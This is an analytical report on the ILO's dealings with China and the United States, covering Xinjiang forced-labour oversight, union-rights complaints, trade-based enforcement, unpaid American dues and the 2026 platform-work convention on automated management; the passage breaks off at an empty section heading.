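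China and the ILO have remained on friendly terms in public. Shen Yiqin, a member of China's cabinet, addressed the June 2026 conference and expressed support for the organisation's founding mission. The ILO's Director-General, Gilbert Houngbo, told her that he highly valued cooperation with China, according to Xinhua's *Chinese state councilor attends International Labour Conference* (2026). In September an ILO representative attended a conference in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, where foreign guests dismissed the forced-labour accusations. *Foreign guests refute 'forced labor' accusations against China's Xinjiang* (Feng, 2026) listed the ILO among the participants. The representative's presence did not imply agreement with the guests, but it was useful to a state newspaper. ILO officials may sound friendlier than the independent experts who write the critical reports partly because the officials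 need China's consent to work in the country and the experts do not.

### What ratification changed

China now has to report on both conventions, and the Committee of Experts can check its laws against their exact terms. Unions and employers' organisations can file representations alleging a breach, and governments that have ratified the same convention can file complaints. The United States could not bring a complaint over Xinjiang under C111 or C122, because it has ratified neither. But it has been bound by C105 since the early 1990s, so it has been able to file a forced-labour complaint against China under that convention since August 2023. It cannot do so under C29, which it has not ratified.

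A complaint can lead to a commission of inquiry, the ILO's most serious form of investigation. The ILO had set up only 14 by 2023, and economic measures followed just once, against Myanmar. Aaron Halegua and Katherine Zhang note that China cannot veto such a step. They overstate the case slightly by saying that employers and workers hold a majority on the Governing Body, since governments hold half of the seats. Still, China would have to win over employer and worker members, who do not answer to foreign ministries. At the Human Rights Council, where only governments vote, members refused in 2022 to debate the UN assessment of Xinjiang.

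Halegua and Zhang predicted in 2023 that more reports about the same practices, under another convention, would be unlikely to change those practices. The evidence since then mostly supports their prediction. The campaigners' coalition found no reform between April 2025 and its submission in February 2026 that made the transfers less coercive, and no new complaint mechanism or independent oversight. The US State Department's *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2025) described a continuing government policy or pattern of widespread forced labour. Both sources are critics of Beijing, and one is a rival government, but UN human rights experts reached a similar view in January 2026. They wrote that in many cases the coercion was so severe that it might amount to enslavement, according to OHCHR's *UN experts alarmed by reports of forced labour* (2026).

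The number of transfers in Xinjiang under the programme the ILO questioned has grown since ratification. By the coalition's figures, it was 3.03 million in 2022, 3.2 million in 2023 and a record 3.4 million by 2025. The region's plan for 2021 to 2025 had projected 13.75 million, an average of 2.75 million a year. These figures count placements, so a worker sent to two jobs in a year appears twice. They also do not separate willing workers from unwilling ones, so they cannot measure forced labour.

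Researchers reported in 2023 that China had closed or repurposed many of the camps in Xinjiang, and labour transfers became the main form of alleged forced labour there. The conventions probably didn't cause this, because the move from camps to ordinary prisons had begun by 2020, before China promised Europe anything. More recently, the authorities have started to track rural households through an "Unemployment Monitoring and Early Warning System". The coalition says they use it to keep transferred workers from leaving their jobs, which would leave fewer visible signs of coercion than periodic recruitment drives.

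Outsiders are also finding it harder to check for forced labour in Xinjiang. In April 2026 Zhang Yabo, a former police officer who had served there until 2023, described armed escorts taking workers to cotton fields and officials confiscating their identity papers to stop them escaping. Such insider testimony is valuable partly because it is rare, and new rules may make it rarer. A regional secrecy law that took effect in March 2026 restricts the movements of former officials who have seen classified information. Two national decrees issued that spring restrict supply-chain investigations that lack state approval and allow China to retaliate against foreigners who apply measures such as forced-labour import bans.

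## How ILO standards reach states that have not ratified them

A government can ban imports made with forced labour without the exporting country's consent, whether or not that country has ratified the ILO's conventions. China now allows retaliation against such bans. The ILO can also ask members for reports on conventions they have not ratified. It can hear complaints about union rights against the United States and China, although neither has ratified C87, on freedom of association, or C98, on collective bargaining.

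### Reports on conventions a state has not ratified

The ILO constitution lets the Governing Body ask members about conventions they have not ratified. Under the follow-up to the 1998 Declaration, members must report every year on any fundamental conventions they have not ratified. Each government describes its relevant law and practice, explains what is holding up ratification and may ask for help. Unions and employers' organisations can comment, and ILO staff compile the answers for the Governing Body. The United States has ratified fewer of the fundamental conventions than China, so it must report on more of them.

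The follow-up is purely promotional, so nobody rules on whether a country has broken a principle, and a government can send much the same answer every year. The United States admitted in 1999 that its law left gaps in union rights, but even this admission did not lead to a change in the law.

### How a complaint proceeds

The ILO set up the Committee on Freedom of Association in 1951, largely to supervise union rights in countries that had not ratified the relevant conventions. A complaint must come from a union, an employers' organisation or a government, not an individual worker. The committee also accepts complaints from local unions where the state controls the national ones.

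ILO staff send the complaint to the government and ask for its reply. If the government does not respond, the committee issues an urgent appeal and may then examine the case without a reply. The two sides can also agree to try conciliation within the country for up to six months. The committee consists of an independent chair and members from governments, employers and workers, and members sit out cases about their own countries. It publishes an interim report to request more information, a definitive report to close the case, or a report in which it asks the government to keep it informed of further steps. The Governing Body then approves the committee's recommendations.

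The Committee on Freedom of Association can refer problems with a country's legislation to the Committee of Experts, which raises them again in its regular reviews, but only if the country has ratified the relevant convention. The committee's workload is heavy. According to the ILO's *411th Report of the Committee on Freedom of Association* (2025), 96 complaints were awaiting replies from governments in June 2025. The committee examined 17 cases on their merits at its meeting that month and singled out eight as serious and urgent.

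### North Carolina's ban on public-sector bargaining

A 1959 North Carolina law voids any contract between a public employer and a union acting as its employees' bargaining agent. A refuse collector in Raleigh may join a union, but the city may not sign an agreement with it. The United Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers of America (UE), which organises public employees in the state, filed a complaint with the ILO on 7 December 2005, which became Case 2460.

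The US government replied in November 2006 and January 2007, according to UE's *UN Labor Panel Finds U.S. in Violation*. It argued that it was not bound by the conventions because it had not ratified them, and that the complaint had no merit anyway because the workers were free to form unions. The committee, whose decisions are not legally binding, found that the ban violated international standards on freedom of association, as JURIST's *UN labor organization asks North Carolina to repeal bargaining ban* (2007) reported. On 3 April 2007 the committee asked Washington to "promote the establishment of a collective bargaining framework" for North Carolina's public sector and to take steps towards repealing the ban, as the Federalist Society recorded. It also offered the ILO's technical help.

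Congress could have overridden the state. In July 2007 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to give police officers and firefighters bargaining rights in states that denied them. The bill was not a response to the ILO, would not have covered teachers or refuse collectors, and never became law. North Carolina's ban was still in force in April 2026, nineteen years after the ILO asked for its repeal. State legislators introduced a repeal bill in the state House in 2025, and the UNC School of Government's *Allow Public Employee Collective Bargaining* (2025) shows that it went to the Rules Committee that March. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Public Employees Deserve A Voice Act* (2026), a similar bill in the state Senate, went to that chamber's Rules Committee on 30 April 2026.

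UE had also joined the Frente Autentico del Trabajo (2006), a Mexican union federation, in a complaint about the same law under the labour side accord to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). That accord mainly required each country to enforce its own labour laws, so it was little help in challenging a law that a state was already enforcing.

### China's detained labour activists

In December 2015 police in Guangdong detained staff of several labour centres that advised workers in disputes with their employers. The International Trade Union Confederation filed a complaint against China on 15 February 2016, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO urges China to allow previously arrested labour activists to continue*. This became Case 3184. According to China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labour rights group, China replied in May and October, but the ILO's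 Committee on Freedom of Association found that its replies gave too little detail about the disputes and the activists' part in them. The committee asked for the court judgments; one of the activists, Meng Han, had just been sentenced to 21 months.

In 2018 workers at Jasic Technology, a Shenzhen manufacturer, tried to form a union, and police detained several of them along with students and recent graduates who had come to support them. The confederation added these arrests to its complaint. It later added the arrest of Wang Jianbing, a labour activist whom police had detained in September 2021 with Huang Xueqin, a women's rights activist. In June 2024 a court sentenced Wang to three and a half years in prison and Huang to five for inciting subversion. The prosecution's evidence included their attendance at online training on non-violent movements.

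When the committee reviewed the case again in June 2025, China reported that eight people arrested in 2018 were now free. It said the courts had punished the activists for crimes they committed during labour disputes, not for union activity. Copies of the judgments might have settled whether this was true, but China said its law gave it no basis for sending them to international organisations. The committee suggested detailed summaries instead. It still lacked answers about 23 people, most of them supporters of the Jasic workers, and again invited China to accept a visit by an ILO mission.

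The committee called for Wang's release in 2023. In April 2025 China told the ILO that he had served his sentence and was free. His sentence of three and a half years, counted from his arrest, would have ended in March 2025, so the committee's appeal probably did not shorten his imprisonment.

China made more concessions in an earlier case, over the arrests of workers after the 1989 protests. Ruofan Ma, a political scientist at Harvard, found in the ILO's archives that a Chinese labour official had formally called some of the committee's requests "utterly unjustifiable" while privately asking ILO staff what to do. By 1992 China had supplied the names of more than 100 detained labour activists and the charges against them. Human Rights Watch and foreign unions used the list to campaign, and Ma credits the list with helping to free many of those named. China was then trying to repair its reputation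 after the army's crackdown, which may be why it cooperated more than it has since 2016. Ma also credits ILO complaints with changes in Chinese labour law. That claim is harder to accept for union rights, since in 1999 the committee was still asking China to amend the Trade Union Law.

### Whether complaints work

The United States and China are hard cases. *International Monitoring and Labor Rights* (Ma, 2025) tests for an average effect across 177 countries between 1985 and 2012, using a union rights index with 21 items on law and 16 on practice. Before weighting, a country loses ten points for a general ban on unions and one point for requiring workers to get permission to join one.

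Ma first examined the routine reviews by the Committee of Experts. Twenty-three countries became subject to these reviews during the period when they completed ratification of both C87 and C98, and Ma compared each with similar countries that had not ratified both. Their laws improved over the next few years, but their treatment of unions in practice did not. Ma then tested whether a country's score rose in the year after new reports from the Committee on Freedom of Association, which examined more than 1,000 complaints over the period. With economic and political conditions held constant, each additional report was associated with a gain of about 0.07 points on law and 0.11 on practice. These gains are small, but a typical complaint produces several reports, and the average country faced about six complaints.

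Ma's explanation is that the two committees receive different information. The experts review reports written by governments, which naturally describe their own laws favourably, whereas a union that files a complaint can name a dismissed organiser and the factory where she worked. This seems broadly right, but unions can also comment on the routine reports, so the contrast is less sharp than Ma suggests.

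The result on practice is also somewhat fragile. The index draws partly on ILO reports, including those on complaints, and when Ma removed the violations that only the ILO had recorded, the effect became smaller and statistically weaker. The estimate also combines countries that had and had not ratified the conventions, so it cannot show that complaints work equally well against both groups. The North Carolina case and Case 3184 suggest that complaints do not work well against large countries that have not ratified.

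Maayan Menashe, a legal scholar at Cambridge, thinks most enforcement of ILO standards happens outside the ILO's own procedures. The ILO has used Article 33, its strongest power, only three times, twice against Myanmar and once against Belarus. *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters* (Menashe, 2026) traces how companies, courts, governments and other international bodies have taken up ILO standards. Its evidence, drawn from treaties, court decisions and earlier research, shows that they increasingly rely on these standards, but not how much workers have gained as a result.

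Courts have also applied ILO standards to states that have not ratified them. The European Court of Human Rights has relied on ILO conventions whether or not the country concerned had ratified them, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights drew heavily on the ILO in a 2021 opinion on union rights. Neither court is much help to American or Chinese workers, because the United States has not accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction and China belongs to no regional human rights court. Trade offers another route, since both countries trade with nearly everyone.

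### Why American trade agreements cite the Declaration

The European Union's recent trade agreements commit both sides to the ILO's core conventions, and the EU's own members have ratified those on union rights. American agreements refer to the 1998 Declaration instead. This approach goes back to a May 2007 deal between House Democrats and George W. Bush's administration, which needed votes for agreements with Peru and other countries. Each country had to adopt and maintain the rights listed in the Declaration, in law and in practice. A footnote limited the ILO-related obligations to the Declaration.

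The footnote protected the United States, because trade agreements bind both sides. If the text had cited C87, the convention on union rights, Peru could have challenged the permanent replacement of American strikers before a trade panel. Congress approves trade agreements by simple majority, so C87 would have bound the United States without the two-thirds Senate vote that ratification requires. Business groups accepted the deal after being assured that it did not incorporate the conventions.

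The disadvantage is that the Declaration names freedom of association as a principle but gives no rules for applying it, so a panel has to find them elsewhere. In 2021 a panel under the EU's agreement with South Korea, which had not yet ratified C87, relied on the decisions of the Committee on Freedom of Association as a "persuasive and authoritative" source. It found parts of Korea's union law inconsistent with the principle. Korea ratified C29, C87 and C98 that April. A panel under an American agreement could reason in a similar way, though the United States could use the footnote to argue against it.

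American trade agreements have also been hard to enforce because the complaining government had to prove that labour violations affected trade. The United States brought a case against Guatemala under a Central American trade agreement for failing to enforce its labour laws. In June 2017 a dispute panel agreed that Guatemala had failed to enforce them, but the United States lost because it had not proved that this gave employers a competitive advantage in trade. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in July 2020, presumes that a violation affects trade unless the accused government proves otherwise. It also lets governments act against a single workplace.

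### The rapid-response procedure

The USMCA's rapid-response mechanism covers freedom of association and collective bargaining. It applies only between Mexico and the United States and between Mexico and Canada. If the United States believes in good faith that a Mexican factory is denying its workers these rights, it asks Mexico to review the matter and may delay final customs settlement on the factory's goods in the meantime. Mexico has ten days to say whether it will do so and 45 days to complete the review. The governments then try to agree on a remedy. If they can't, an independent panel may investigate. The United States can eventually withdraw the factory's tariff preferences, impose penalties or, for repeat offenders, refuse entry to its goods.

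The United States had used the procedure more than 30 times by January 2025, always for workplaces in Mexico. The first case involved a General Motors pickup truck plant in Silao. In April 2021, while workers there were voting on whether to keep an established union's contract, officials found that someone had destroyed some ballots. The United States requested a review in May. The two governments agreed on a new vote, and the ILO sent observers at their request. In August the workers rejected the contract by 3,214 votes to 2,623. The following February they chose an independent union, which negotiated a pay rise of 8.5 per cent in May 2022.

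General Motors had good reason to cooperate, since pickup trucks without the preference face an American tariff of 25 per cent. The case took about a year. The procedure does not always work so well: in April 2024, the first panel to rule under it decided it had no jurisdiction over a long-running dispute at a Mexican mine.

American workplaces are much harder to reach. Mexico can bring a claim only about rights that workers are owed under an "enforced order" of the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that administers the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA). The board cannot compel an employer to obey its orders and must ask a federal appeals court to enforce them. The employer must therefore have already lost before the board and, on the natural reading of "enforced order", in court as well. Mexico cannot bring claims about farm workers or public employees, because the NLRA does not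 cover them. The United States thus accepted an outside check only on orders its own institutions had already made, even though Mexico had to rewrite its labour law as part of the bargain.

### Import bans on goods made with forced labour

A country can ban imports without the exporting country's agreement. The US Tariff Act of 1930 forbids imports made with forced labour. It defines forced labour in nearly the same words as C29, the forced-labour convention that the ILO adopted the same month and the United States never ratified. For decades the ban had almost no effect because it exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity. Congress removed the exemption in an act of 2015, and customs officers began to use the law much more often.

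The ban still required officials to find evidence about particular goods, and foreign inspectors could not work freely in Xinjiang. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act therefore moved the burden of proof to importers. Since 21 June 2022, American customs has presumed that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, involves forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. The list had 144 companies by January 2025. By that summer, customs officers had stopped more than 16,000 shipments, worth over $3.5 billion, and refused entry to more than half of them. Many of the shipments came from countries other than China, such as Malaysia and Vietnam, because the presumption also covers goods assembled elsewhere with material from Xinjiang, such as solar panels.

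The Senate unanimously passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act in December 2021, while C87, the ILO convention on freedom of association, had been before it since 1949. The act imposed its main costs on importers and foreign producers and did not change how Americans employ people. Its effect on Xinjiang's workers is doubtful, because official labour transfers there have grown since it took effect. A factory can still sell its cotton in China or to countries without a ban, and its American customer can buy elsewhere.

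In November 2024 the EU adopted its own ban on products made with forced labour, which is due to apply from 14 December 2027. The ban takes its definition of forced labour from C29 and covers products from every country, including those made in the EU and those meant for export. It does not presume that products from any region were made with forced labour, so authorities must establish that a product was before they can order it off the market. This will be difficult where they cannot visit the factory. The European Commission will lead investigations when the suspected forced labour is outside the EU.

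### Hypocrisy, protection and the size of the market

Mexican autoworkers obtained a new vote with American help, under principles that the United States will not accept in treaty form, while a refuse collector in Raleigh still cannot have a union contract. American law also bars goods made by convicts abroad, while the use of private prisons at home is an obstacle to ratifying C29. It is therefore fair to call the United States hypocritical, but that does not make the Mexican vote a mistake, and the workers who won it would presumably rather have had American help than not.

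China alleges protectionism when it calls forced-labour claims a pretext for tariffs. The 1998 Declaration warns that "labour standards should not be used for protectionist trade purposes", and Menashe quotes Francis Maupain, a former ILO legal adviser, who thought references to the ILO gave the EU's trade policy "a veneer of multilateral respectability". Higher wages in Silao do benefit American autoworkers. But the ILO's founders had a similar motive, so an enforcer's self-interest does not by itself discredit a standard. It matters more whether the enforcer applies the same rule to its own producers. The EU's ban, as written, covers EU producers too, while the rapid-response procedure hardly applies to American ones.

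Defenders of trade pressure reply that access to a large market does more to enforce labour standards than ratification does. Cambodia is good evidence for part of this claim. In 1999 the United States agreed to let in more Cambodian clothing if the country substantially complied with its own labour law and international standards, with the ILO as monitor. Cambodia ratified C87 and C98 that year. Ma compared Cambodia with a weighted combination of countries that had ratified neither, and found that its labour laws scored nearly seven points higher on average in the following years. Ma found no such change in Canada or Mexico after NAFTA, which did not involve ILO monitoring. But Cambodia's treatment of unions in practice did not measurably improve.

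Factories can respond to market pressure in the same selective way. *Between legitimacy and cost*, a study of 6,500 factory assessments in seven countries from 2015 to 2021, argues that suppliers tend to respect the parts of union rights that improve their standing and violate those that cost them money. The data came from Better Work, a programme the ILO helps run in clothing factories. Reporting duties without penalties are even weaker. Under Britain's Modern Slavery Act, a company can comply by publishing a statement that it has taken no steps against slavery in its supply chain.

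Standards can reach non-ratifying states in this way only through things that cross borders. Cotton from Xinjiang has to pass through customs to reach an American shop, but refuse collection in Raleigh is never exported. Countries that have ratified the Maritime Labour Convention may also inspect visiting ships from countries that have not. Goods must be traceable as well, since a customs officer cannot tell from a finished shirt who picked the cotton. China's new limits on supply-chain investigations make tracing harder.

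The standard also needs an enforcer with a large market, which is why the EU can apply its AI law to foreign developers and a small country would struggle to. Mexico, which depends heavily on American customers, has little such power over the United States, but the EU has more. Its forced-labour ban could in principle cover American goods that prisoners make for private companies, because C29 does not exempt all such work.

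## American withdrawal in 1977 and unpaid dues in 2025 and 2026

The ILO sets its members' dues mainly by the size of their economies, regardless of how many conventions they have ratified. The United States owes 22 per cent of the regular budget, the largest share, which gives it power over the organisation separate from its decisions on particular treaties. When it left in 1977, the ILO lost its contributions. More recently it has remained a member but has not paid its dues for 2024, 2025 and 2026.

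### Leaving and returning

The dispute that led to the 1977 withdrawal began in 1970, when the ILO appointed a Soviet official as an assistant director-general and Congress withheld the American contribution. The United States withheld money several times over the next few years, according to Schaefer and Pletka. In 1975 the ILO gave observer status to the Palestine Liberation Organization. That November, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger gave notice that the United States would leave unless the ILO reformed.

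Kissinger complained that many worker and employer delegates, chiefly those from communist countries, were "wholly under the domination of government", which defeated the purpose of giving them separate votes. He also said that the ILO showed an "appallingly selective concern" for human rights, that its conference had passed resolutions against Israel without first holding an inquiry, and that it spent too much time on political questions outside its mandate.

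Under the ILO constitution, a member that wants to leave must give two years' notice and settle its debts. The 1977 conference did not adopt the reforms the United States wanted, and President Carter let the US notice take effect that November. The ILO lost about a quarter of its budget and had to cut staff and programmes.

President Carter brought the United States back into the ILO in February 1980. He credited the organization with making worker and employer delegates more independent, investigating human rights in Eastern Europe, restoring due process and becoming less political. These changes match Kissinger's complaints almost point by point. Carter had reason to describe them generously when announcing the return, but the withdrawal seems to have put effective pressure on the ILO. It probably helped that the ILO knew what it had to do to regain American funding.

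### Staying without paying

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all international organisations the United States belonged to or funded. The review missed its August deadline. In January 2026 the White House published a list of 66 bodies the country would leave and stop funding, but the ILO was not among them. Brett Schaefer, writing in RealClearWorld, describes the ILO and many other large organisations as still "in limbo".

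The ILO had already lost voluntary American grants, which pay for projects outside the regular budget. Malay Mail (2025) reported in May that the United States had closed some 50 projects, ending around 200 jobs at the ILO, which had about 3,500 staff.

The unpaid dues are a larger problem. By April 2026 the United States owed 173 million Swiss francs for 2024 and 2025 and another 84 million for 2026, a total of 257 million francs (about $328 million), according to figures from the ILO's website reported by AFP (2026). The 84 million francs is 22 per cent of what the ILO charges all its members in a year, so the total American debt equals about two-thirds of that annual sum. *The Trump Administration’s Abandonment of the ILO Harms Workers* (2026), published on 28 September by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, still put the debt at roughly $300 million.

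Other countries pay late too, but the United States owed 70 per cent of the 368 million francs that members had not paid by 17 July 2026, according to the Thai news site Prachatai (2026). Some of the total was dues for 2026 that members might still pay before the year ended. However, two-thirds of the American debt was from earlier years.

The administration has been more willing to pay the United Nations itself. In August 2026 it told Congress that it planned to pay $725 million towards the UN's regular budget and $125 million towards peacekeeping (Amiri and Lee 2026, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*). The administration had earlier demanded sweeping reforms in return for its support. The ILO collects its own dues, so this payment would not reduce what the United States owes the ILO.

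Gilbert Houngbo, the ILO's Director-General, told the Governing Body in November 2025 that the crisis was "unprecedented in recent decades" (Hürriyet Daily News, *ILO wracked by 'unprecedented' crisis*). The ILO had prepared for either a modest fall in income or a shortfall of up to 20 per cent in 2026–27. Houngbo thought the larger shortfall more likely (The Jakarta Post, *ILO wracked by unprecedented crisis*, 2025).

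The ILO has since frozen hiring and non-essential travel, and it may move dozens of staff out of Geneva. Its reform plans would remove about 120 posts by 2029, and several hundred more if it needs further savings. Co-op News' *ILO restructure puts pressure on co-ops and social economy unit* describes the uncertain future of a unit that the ILO has maintained since 1920. The effect on supervision is harder to judge, but the independent experts who review countries' reports depend on ILO staff to prepare the files, so a smaller staff would probably make reviews of every country slower or less thorough.

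The ILO's formal sanction against a debtor is loss of its vote, which the constitution imposes once a member's arrears reach the amount of its dues for the previous two full years, unless the conference accepts that the member could not help falling behind. The United States still had its vote in June 2026, when it opposed the new convention on platform work. *Contributions to the budget of the International Labour Organization for 2027* (Houngbo, 2026), a letter to the Estonian government, says the next dues are payable on 1 January 2027. If the United States has paid nothing by then, it will owe about three years' dues, for 2024 to 2026, which is well over the limit, and the bill for 2027 will bring its debt to around 340 million francs.

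These rules make it easier, at least for a while, to stop paying than to leave. A member that stops paying keeps its seat and, for about two years, its vote, but to leave properly it has to clear its debts and give up that seat.

### The deputy director-general's post

By an unwritten rule, the largest contributor's candidate becomes the ILO's deputy director-general. Celeste Drake, a former adviser to President Biden, left the post in September 2025, and Washington wanted Nels Nordquist, a former economic adviser to Trump, to replace her. AFP's *Concerns at ILO over expected appointment of close Trump advisor* (2025) reported unease in Geneva, where the staff union's head questioned Washington's stance on labour rights. Sources told Reuters reporters Le Poidevin and Farge that the ILO had "frozen" the appointment because staff and member states feared it would give Washington too much influence.

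They had some grounds for concern. In an August 2025 memo, the White House had cancelled $107 million in funding and said that the ILO "works to unionise foreign workers and punish US corporate interests abroad". According to AFP, both the criticism and the cancellation later disappeared from the memo.

Nordquist eventually withdrew. In April 2026 the ILO appointed Sheng Li, a senior official at the US Department of Labor, to oversee its five policy departments from July. Le Poidevin and Farge (2026) reported in *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues* that the ILO rescinded the appointment on 1 June because the United States had still not paid. Three diplomats told them that the ILO wanted at least $50 million, less than a sixth of the debt. The ILO denied issuing an ultimatum and said the United States could still settle its arrears and regain "its position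 as the largest contributor".

According to Reuters, a draft State Department budget had proposed $50 million for the ILO in 2026, so Washington could probably have met the request. If the diplomats were right, the ILO was prepared to put an official from a hostile administration in charge of its policy work in return for a small part of what that administration owed. Offering this was a considerable concession, although the ILO showed some firmness by withdrawing the offer.

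### The arguments over paying

Schaefer and Pletka make the fullest case that the ILO is worth little to Americans at home. They point out that U.S. labour laws would stay in place if the United States left. They also accuse the ILO of overreach for taking up subjects such as climate change when it could be helping countries apply the standards they already have. The current government has a more specific objection, as the U.S. Department of Labor's international priorities include "preventing regulation of the platform economy and of artificial intelligence" that harms American workers or businesses. An administration with that aim has an obvious reason not to pay for an organisation that drafts such rules.

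The charge of bias was stronger in the 1970s than it is now. In 2021 Schaefer and Pletka criticised the ILO's reluctance to confront China over Xinjiang. They also objected that the official Chinese union federation, the ACFTU, had held a full seat on the Governing Body since about 2011. Kissinger had objected to worker delegates of this kind. But the Committee of Experts has since repeatedly criticised China's labour programmes in Xinjiang, and Schaefer now considers its criticism more forceful than what China generally receives from UN bodies.

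None of this is a good argument for the present policy of staying in the ILO without paying dues. Schaefer and Pletka recommended that the United States stay and use its position to press for reform. They noted that amending the ILO constitution needs the consent of at least five of the ten permanent members of the Governing Body, which gives the large economies considerable power if they act together. Schaefer argues that delay and secrecy over the review have since weakened American influence. This seems right, because an unexplained debt gives the ILO much less to act on than Kissinger's four complaints did.

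American business groups want the government to fund the ILO. In *U.S. Business Community Urges Trump Administration Immediately Restoring/Continuing Funding* (2026), a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio dated 2 September, the American Apparel & Footwear Association and nine other associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that ILO standards keep foreign companies from gaining an unfair advantage over American ones. The administration's recent trade agreements, such as those with Cambodia and Jordan, require countries to uphold these standards, and the associations expected such protections to weaken without American support for the ILO. They also warned that if the United States withdrew, other governments could use the ILO against American firms, and American employers would lose their vote at the annual conference. They conceded a "pressing need for deep reforms".

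The associations have their own interest in American funding, because companies that buy abroad benefit from ILO monitoring of foreign factories. Imports make up 97 per cent of the clothes, shoes and accessories sold in the United States, according to AAFA (2025). The AFL-CIO supports American funding too. One of the signatories, the US Council for International Business, has long opposed ratifying C87, on freedom of association. That opposition is compatible with supporting the funding because ILO standards can restrain its members' foreign competitors without changing American law, as with C182, the child-labour convention it supported in 1999.

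### China's share

China's share of dues in the UN system has grown, largely because its economy has. At the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), another UN agency, it rose from 15.3 per cent in 2025 (FAO, *Regular Programme Contributions*, 2025) to 20 per cent in 2026, while the American share stayed at 22 per cent (FAO, *Regular Programme Contributions*, 2026). The ILO bases its dues on the same UN formula, so China's share there is probably similar. If so, the two countries together owe about 42 per cent of the ILO's budget, though neither has ratified its main conventions on union rights.

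Le Poidevin reported in October 2025 that China was also among the members behind on their ILO dues. But if China pays and the United States does not, China will be the ILO's largest actual contributor, and the custom that has given Americans the deputy's post would favour a Chinese candidate.

There is little evidence that China has already gained influence at the ILO. The Select Committee's *Inside China's Strategy to Reshape the United Nations*, written from an openly American point of view, argues that Chinese money and staff have increased Beijing's influence across the UN. That may be true of the system as a whole, but the ILO's experts kept criticising China's labour programmes during the financial crisis. If China was trying to use its money to prevent such criticism, it did not succeed.

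### What the ILO can still say to its largest contributors

American debts have not visibly stopped the ILO's criticism either. The conference adopted the platform-work convention over American opposition when the United States already owed more than 250 million francs. The ILO's structure helps, because neither the independent experts nor the conference delegates have to find the money to pay salaries each month.

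The pressure on the Director-General shows most clearly in the decisions he controls, such as the offer to Li. Cost-cutting can also make it harder to tell financial decisions from political ones. The ILO Staff Union (2025) called parts of the reorganisation "politically motivated", citing, for example, a plan to move the regional office for the Arab states from Beirut to Doha, which it said would save very little.

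The ILO's finances were an issue in Houngbo's re-election as Director-General. According to WOZ's *Internationale Arbeitsorganisation* (2026), his main challenger, Yolanda Díaz of Spain, wanted a fundamental change of course, with more emphasis on human and labour rights. The leaders of the international employers' and union federations backed Houngbo, and the Governing Body re-elected him on 16 November. He has promised to strengthen supervision and make the ILO financially sustainable (Xinhua, *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General*, 2026), but he will find it hard to do both without American dues.

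Dependence on the United States has therefore limited what the ILO can afford to do more than what it is willing to say. The cuts affect its work in every country, including the scrutiny of China that the United States says it wants. The ILO also has little leverage over a large debtor. It can refuse the debtor a senior post or suspend its vote, but a government that doubts the value of membership may not mind either penalty.

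## The 2026 convention on platform work and automated management

C193, the convention that the United States opposed in June 2026, is the ILO's most direct test on artificial intelligence so far. It covers platform work, or jobs found through an app or website, such as driving passengers, delivering meals or labelling images. Le Poidevin cites World Bank estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people do gig work through apps. C193 is also the first ILO convention with rules on automated management, the use of software, including AI, to assign, monitor, pay, rate or dismiss workers. The conference adopted it on 12 June by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, and China voted in favour.

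### Whom the convention covers

The convention defines a digital labour platform as a business that uses automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid services on request. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads this as excluding websites that only carry job advertisements. De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, assisted the workers' group during the negotiations, and his readings of disputed phrases usually favour workers.

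The convention covers both employees and self-employed people who work through a platform, in person or online. Including self-employed people matters because labour laws often protect only employees, and many platforms treat their workers as self-employed even where software sets the price and chooses the next job. Governments may exclude some platforms or workers in certain circumstances, but they must consult on the exclusions and review them, according to Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026), a summary by an alliance of employment law firms.

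Article 9 requires governments to ensure that workers have the correct legal status, "guided mainly by the facts" of how they work and how the platform pays them. Suppose a driver's contract describes her as an independent business, but she cannot set her fares, refuse many trips or build up her own customers. A labour inspector should look at those facts and not just at the contract. The convention does not presume that she is an employee, whereas the European Union's 2024 directive on platform work contains such a presumption, which the platform must rebut.

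### Disclosure, review and deactivation

Under Article 13, a platform that uses automated systems to monitor or evaluate workers, or to generate decisions about their work, must tell them so before they start. It must also tell them how far those systems affect their working conditions or access to work, and give workers' representatives the same information. These duties apply to both employees and the self-employed.

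Article 15 gives workers two rights when an automated system makes a decision about them. They can ask for a written explanation of any significant decision that harms their working arrangements and access to work. They can also ask for a review, "as appropriate", if the decision withholds money they are owed, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement. A courier whose software starts offering her half as many deliveries could therefore ask for an explanation but not a review, although the loss of income might be as serious as a suspension.

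The convention is less clear about whether a person must carry out the review. It requires "appropriate human involvement", which De Stefano argues must mean a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision, because software that repeats its own calculation has not reviewed anything. The EU's closing statement to the negotiating committee, *ILC114* (2026), similarly welcomed "the principle of human review". This reading is more sensible, but a government could claim to comply if an employee approved a hundred automated answers an hour. The ILO's Committee of Experts would probably have to address this question once countries had ratified the convention.

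Article 17 requires governments to prohibit deactivation on "discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds". De Stefano thinks "unlawful" can include arbitrary decisions that breach general principles such as good faith. That reading may work in a country whose contract law recognises such a principle, but the article adds much less where a company may end a contractor's agreement for almost any reason.

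Other articles limit how platforms may use the data behind these decisions. Platforms may process workers' personal data only for the legitimate purpose for which they collected it, and may not reuse it in ways that conflict with the convention. De Stefano gives the example of a platform that analyses its data to predict which workers are likely to organise. Workers can also ask to see, correct or erase their data, subject to record-keeping laws. Under Article 5, a rider who reasonably stops work because a storm has made the roads dangerous should not suffer "undue consequences". De Stefano reads this as ruling out penalties that the app applies automatically.

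### What the negotiators weakened or left out

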